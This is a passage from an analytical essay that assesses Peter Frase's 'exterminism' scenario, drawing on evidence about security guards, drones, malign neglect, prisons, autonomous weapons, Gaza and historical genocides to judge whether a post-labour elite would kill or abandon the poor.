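Vincent Geloso and Vadim Kufenko proposed a different cause, prohibition, in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?* (2017). They argue that bans on drugs and alcohol create markets in which nobody can sue, so sellers settle disputes by violence. The violence spreads distrust and police have less time for other crimes, so ordinary businesses hire guards. Geloso and Kufenko tested this only for drugs, by comparing the 50 states and the District of Columbia. States that spent 1% more per head on enforcing drug laws had 0.42% to 0.49% more security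 guards per inhabitant. The link with inequality was significant for only one of six measures, a Census Bureau index of household incomes.

That shows the inequality result is fragile, but it doesn't settle the matter. With the one measure that did work, a typical difference in inequality between states went with about 20% more guards, compared with roughly 13% to 15% for a typical difference in drug enforcement spending. The study also has only one observation for each of 51 places, so it can't show what causes what, and states with more crime may spend more on both drug enforcement and guards. Geloso and Kufenko call their explanation complementary to the inequality one. But if they are even partly right, a government could reduce the number of guards by changing its drug laws, without changing the distribution of wealth.

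### Whether the guards would stay loyal

None of these studies examines whether guards would keep obeying. Disobedience would be a serious problem for Frase's elite, because human guards are workers whom the owners still need. Guards are also armed, and they would leave the enclave undefended if they quit.

In *Survival of the Richest*, a 2018 essay he later expanded into a book, the writer Douglas Rushkoff describes being paid to speak at a resort, where his audience turned out to be five wealthy men from finance. They wanted to know how to survive what they called "the event", which might be environmental collapse, nuclear war or a virus. One had nearly finished building his bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his security force once money was worthless. The men considered locking the food supply with a combination only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars,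 or using robots. Rushkoff suggested that they treat their guards very well now.

It is one man's story about five people he doesn't name, so we can't judge from it how common such plans are. The difficulty is old. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

Most rulers have nevertheless kept their guards, usually by paying them better than the people they controlled and by setting one force to watch another. An enclave could also offer guards a place inside for their families, which would be worth almost anything if people outside were starving, so Frase describes the enforcers as "a lucky few". By contrast, the Center for American Progress' *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet* reports that flat wages and poor benefits force many American security officers today to rely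 on public support such as Medicaid.

Keeping guards loyal would use resources that the elite withdrew to protect. In the previous section's invented society of 1,000 units, ten owners used 50 units each. If they hired 25 guards, each with three dependants, and gave all 100 people 2 units, this would take 200 units and leave each owner 30. Supplying everybody would leave each owner only 1. In the 1,400-unit society, however, supplying everybody would leave each owner 41, which is more than they would keep if they hired the guards. Owners there would choose guards only if they feared that people would keep asking for more. Withdrawal that relies on human guards is therefore a sensible choice for the rich only when scarcity is severe.

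Frase gets around both problems by automating the guards. He suggests in the essay that surveillance drones could replace human police, and he describes drones protecting the fortresses of the rich, though alongside private military contractors. A drone has no family to feed and can't sympathise with the people outside. If drones were cheap enough, a wall would cost even the owners in the 1,400-unit society less than welfare.

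But someone has to program, repair and supply the drones, so the owners would still depend on a few technicians, any one of whom might do more damage than a single guard could. *Elysium* shows the weaknesses of both human and automated guards. The station's human mercenary, Kruger, kills the defence secretary who employs him and tries to seize power. The robots never rebel, but they obey the central computer, and after the hero's allies rewrite the list of citizens, a robot refuses the president's order to arrest one of those allies.

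Frase thinks withdrawal into enclaves is unstable. As long as a desperate majority exists outside, the rich must fear that it will one day break through, and he expects this fear to lead them towards killing. Reliable drones would weaken that motive, because the better they guarded the perimeter, the less of a threat the people outside would pose.

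## From policing and drones to mass death

In Frase's Jacobin essay, the elite move from hiding to killing because they fear that the walls will one day fail. An example with invented figures shows why even a small danger could matter. If the people outside have a 1% chance of breaking in each year, they have about a 40% chance over fifty years. An elite with a 10% chance of losing a war of extermination might then decide that the war was safer. But if better drones cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the fifty-year risk falls to about 5%, and starting the war becomes the more dangerous choice.

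The book also compares workers with horses, as Green recounts. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that workers might dwindle in number as horses did after the combustion engine, when it made little sense to keep idle horses. The United States had 21.5 million horses in 1900 and 3 million in 1960. Owners bred fewer and got rid of those they couldn't use, without needing to hate them. But the poor, unlike horses, have no owner who must pay to feed them and can legally have them killed. Some of them also have votes, weapons or relatives in the army.

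### Killing and letting die

Open genocide needs somebody to order it, people or machines to carry it out, and a way to deal with those who object, whereas malign neglect needs only that help doesn't arrive. Pasquale's Commonweal review accordingly treats systematic killing as a possible result of scarcity in a very unequal society, and neglect as "virtually guaranteed".

*In Time*, the film Frase discusses in his essay, shows how neglect can kill people through rising prices, without anyone having to shoot them. Its characters pay for everything with the time they have left to live, and the cost of living in the poor districts keeps rising, so people there keep running out of time and dying.

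Ireland in the 1840s came close to this. About a million people died after blight destroyed the potato crop, while merchants kept exporting grain, sometimes under army escort. Landlords had to pay the local poor tax for their smallest tenants and could often earn more from cattle, so many evicted families who had nothing to eat. The British government had no plan to exterminate the Irish, but it restricted relief, partly to spare taxpayers and partly because officials thought aid would make people idle.

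Governments can also let people die when the saving is small. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, although foreign aid took up only about 1% of the federal budget. A study in The Lancet projected that the cuts could cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030. That number comes from a model and depends on how much of the funding other donors replace, but even a tenth of it would be about 1.4 million deaths.

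The people at risk from those cuts couldn't vote in American elections. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because its government would have to answer to voters for one. Democracies have been much less reliable at preventing deaths abroad, so neglect is a greater danger to poor foreigners than to poor citizens.

Montag (2020), writing about the pandemic, argued that a state that lets people die still needs violence to compel those who refuse to die. The soldiers who guarded Irish grain served this purpose.

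### Police, prisons and drone strikes

Frase calls exterminism "the story of the militarization of the world", and much of his present-day evidence is about states policing, locking up or bombing people.

For decades, a Defense Department programme has given American police surplus rifles and armoured vehicles. In a 2018 study of American SWAT teams, the political scientist Jonathan Mummolo found that Maryland police sent them more often to places with more Black residents, even after he allowed for crime rates. Nationally, he found no sign that having a team reduced violent crime or protected officers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to provide local police with more military equipment.

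More than a thousand American police departments have drones, and a growing number send one to an emergency ahead of officers. These drones mostly carry cameras. But in 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to deliver explosives that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let their police use robots this way, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Such equipment would help an elite put down a revolt, but so far elected politicians have largely decided how police may use it.

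On prisons, Frase relies on the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore. The Avery Review calls her book *Golden Gulag* (2007) a landmark study of prison expansion. California's prison population grew roughly fivefold between 1982 and 2000, although by Gilmore's account crime had already peaked. She argued that by building prisons, the state put to use idle land, capital and administrative capacity, as well as many people who had lost their place in the economy. According to Mastrobattista's *The Environments and Lifestyles of an Exterminist Future*, Frase takes from her the lesson that prison effectively eliminates large numbers of people from society.

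But it does so at great expense. California spends more than $100,000 a year on each prisoner, and now holds about half as many as it did at the 2006 peak. Court rulings caused part of that decline. In 2005 a federal judge found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days because medical care was so bad, and in 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce overcrowding. Most of the prisoners couldn't vote, but they used the courts to reduce the malign neglect in California's prisons.

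Drone strikes come closer to routine killing. Ganguly (2024) reports that worldwide use of armed drones rose by 1,200% between 2004 and 2012. Frase's essay appeared shortly after an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom the government accused of directing terrorism. Frase took the lack of public outrage as a sign that mass killing was less unthinkable than people supposed. In the passage that e-flux excerpted, Purdy wondered whether such strikes might foreshadow a permanent way to weed out "the most inconvenient people". Starting in September 2025, the American military also attacked boats that it accused of smuggling drugs, killing more than a hundred people without trial.

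These cases show that a democracy will kill people far away on suspicion, at little risk to itself. But the government chose its targets because it considered them enemies or criminals, regardless of whether anyone needed their labour.

### Conscience, refusal and autonomous weapons

Frase also suggests that machines make killing easier on the conscience. Ganguly quotes a Vietnam-era prediction that computerised war "will not produce My Lais" (massacres by soldiers who come face to face with villagers) because it would remove the bond of humanity between enemies.

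There is some evidence that distance makes it easier to harm people. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they believed were the strongest electric shocks to a man in another room. The figure was 30% when participants had to press his hand onto the shock plate. But an American military study in 2013 found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, so working through a screen doesn't reliably protect pilots from psychological harm. Mass killing doesn't require distance either, since many of the killers in Rwanda in 1994 used machetes on their neighbours.

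Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, which Frase uses in the book's exterminism chapter, raises the same question. Ender, a gifted child, destroys an alien species while believing that he is playing a training simulation. His commanders hide the truth because they doubt that his conscience would let him do it knowingly, even by remote control.

A fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision, would make such deception unnecessary. Removing the human decision probably matters more to Frase's scenario than moral distance does, because rulers have often fallen when their troops refused to shoot. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. An elite with reliable autonomous weapons would no longer have to fear such a mutiny.

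Militaries have partly automated their attacks. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, and some used software to finish an attack after jamming cut the link to the operator, who had usually chosen the target. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution for further talks on them, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a binding agreement by 2026. A 2023 US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which permits a good deal of autonomy.

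The laws of war already prohibit deliberately killing civilians, whatever the weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would keep in place the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. It would do less to stop cheap drones from helping the weaker side. Rebels in Myanmar adapted commercial drones to attack the army, and people outside an enclave could use them to attack its walls.

### The "Party of Death"

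Frase applied exterminism to the pandemic in *The Rise of the Party of Death* (Jacobin, March 2020). He argued that part of the ruling class, centred on the Republican Party but not confined to it, was choosing loss of life over loss of profit. Lucas Spiro, reviewing the book again for The Arts Fuse, took the article to mean that exterminism was already under way. Frase's answer to exterminism was "disaster socialism", using the emergency to push through structural change.

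He had some grounds for alarm. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, said that many grandparents would risk their lives to preserve the country for their grandchildren. "If that's the exchange, I'm all in," he said. Common Dreams (2020) printed his remarks with an angry reply. Montag described workers who had no right to unemployment benefits and so had to work no matter how unsafe the conditions were. Spectre's *Why the Boss Is Happy to Let You Die* complains that governments let bars and restaurants stay open long after they should have shut.

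But all of this shows that employers needed workers. An elite with no use for labour would have had no reason to hurry people back to work, and could have stayed in its enclaves until the epidemic ended. The pressure to reopen is evidence of ruthless exploitation, which Frase distinguishes from exterminism.

Governments also did a great deal to keep people alive. *The Biopolitics of the Coronavirus Pandemic* cites an estimate that one person in five had lived under some form of lockdown, at a huge cost to business. Frase's article quoted a warning of 30% unemployment in the United States, but the rate peaked at a little under 15%. The federal government sent cheques to most households and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The US poverty rate, by the Census Bureau measure that counts such aid, fell by 2.6 percentage points in 2020. Old people, most of whom no longer worked, were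 among the first to be offered vaccines.

The record was much worse across borders. By the end of 2021, when rich countries were giving third vaccine doses, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a first. This fits malign neglect better than anything Patrick said, and it happened without full automation.

### Gaza and surplus population

Some writers on the left have used the idea of surplus population to explain the war in Gaza. Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took around 250 hostages. Israel's government describes the war that followed as self-defence, intended to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. It blames Hamas for civilian deaths, saying the group fights from among civilians. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025. In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that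 Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies.

In *Palestine and Global Crisis*, Robinson (2024) argues that genocide is most likely where a dominant group wants people's land and resources but has no use for their labour. He says Native Americans were in this position and Palestinians now are too, because Israel began replacing many Palestinian workers in the 1990s with migrants from countries such as Thailand and China. Jacobin's *Gaza and the Economy of Genocide* also argues that Gazans' expulsion from Israel's economy helped create the conditions for genocide.

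The employment record only partly fits this. According to Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, the number of Palestinians working in the Israeli economy with permits rose from about 77,000 in 2012 to 178,000 in late 2023, though Gazans were shut out from 2006 until 2022. After the attack, the government cancelled more than 140,000 permits. Al-Shabaka reports that two ministers presented the workers as a threat from within, while the economy minister proposed bringing in tens of thousands of foreign workers. It estimates the cost of the labour shortage to Israel at more than $800 million a month.

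So Israel gave up workers it was still using, at heavy economic cost, which suggests that fear and politics mattered more than any lack of demand for their labour. It also sought other workers to replace them, whereas Frase's elite would use machines. Employers can make one group superfluous by hiring another, but they then depend on the newcomers. Robinson himself says economic pressure leads to genocide only under certain political and ideological conditions, and only when a state has the means and the will to carry it out.

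### Would an elite do it?

Purdy's phrase "a somewhat hysterical dystopia" sounds harsher alone than in the full sentence on Verso's page for the book, where he wrote that such a dystopia is "worth the time of day" in an exercise meant to guide political movements. The scenario can be somewhat exaggerated and still work as a warning, but as an account of what an elite would probably do, it needs an explanation of why the people who could stop the killing wouldn't.

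The rich compete with one another, and a losing faction could look for allies among the poor. A war of extermination would also be costly and dangerous, so each rich person would prefer that others fight it, just as each would prefer that others pay for redistribution. This disunity makes open genocide harder but neglect more likely, because no food gets sent if everyone waits for someone else to send it.

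Family ties and moral norms also protect people who produce nothing, such as small children and severely disabled people, but these protections have failed before. Perhaps the nearest precedent for Frase's last step is the Nazi regime's murder of disabled patients, which began in 1939. The regime regarded them as a burden on the nation and a threat to its supposed racial health, and one of its statisticians calculated how much food and money the killings would save over ten years. Relatives became suspicious, and in August 1941 Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the murders from the pulpit. Hitler halted the gassing of patients that month, after about 70,000 deaths. Public protest made the killing less open but did not end it, and doctors continued to murder patients with drugs and starvation.

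Most genocides had main causes other than the victims' economic uselessness. The Nazis murdered Jews even when the war economy badly needed their labour, and Rwanda's extremists organised the killing of Tutsi during a civil war to hold on to power. Frase could reply that no earlier elite could do without workers, so we can't infer from history how such an elite would behave. That is a fair answer, but it leaves his mechanism without a clear precedent. In the cases we know, the killers usually believed their victims were dangerous or subhuman, and an elite that merely found people useless would probably need a similar belief too.

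Szetela complains that Frase says little about political struggle. Frase supports a basic income and a shorter working week, but Szetela finds none of the close study of strategy that he admires in the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. The New Inquiry makes a similar point about the socialist chapter, where Frase has to assume that society can become more equal and doesn't explain how. The omission matters most for exterminism, because the majority would have years after losing their jobs to vote, organise, bargain with soldiers or seize the machines before they were killed. The scenario requires all of these efforts to fail.

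### After the killing

Frase ends the chapter by asking what would follow if the rich succeeded. With the "excess" people gone, he suggests, they could retire the combat drones, take apart the surveillance and eventually forget the brutal morality of the war. The survivors would live in equality and abundance, which is his definition of communism. In the invented society of 1,000 units and ten owners, each owner would have 100 units once the other 990 people were dead.

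Mass killing would be less likely to produce equality than abundance. The survivors would be people who had killed for a higher standard of living, or their heirs, and some would control more machines than others. If they came to want more than 100 units each, they would have the same reason to turn on one another.

Frase supports the idea with his own country's history. As a descendant of European settlers, he writes, "I'm the beneficiary of a genocide." He adds that the surviving Native Americans are few, poor and isolated enough for most other Americans to ignore. The parallel is imperfect. Settlers in California, for example, forced Native people to work for them as well as killing them and taking their land. The settlers' society also didn't become equal, since it kept millions of people in slavery until the Civil War. American history better supports Frase's point that people can live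 comfortably on the proceeds of mass killing and seldom think about it.
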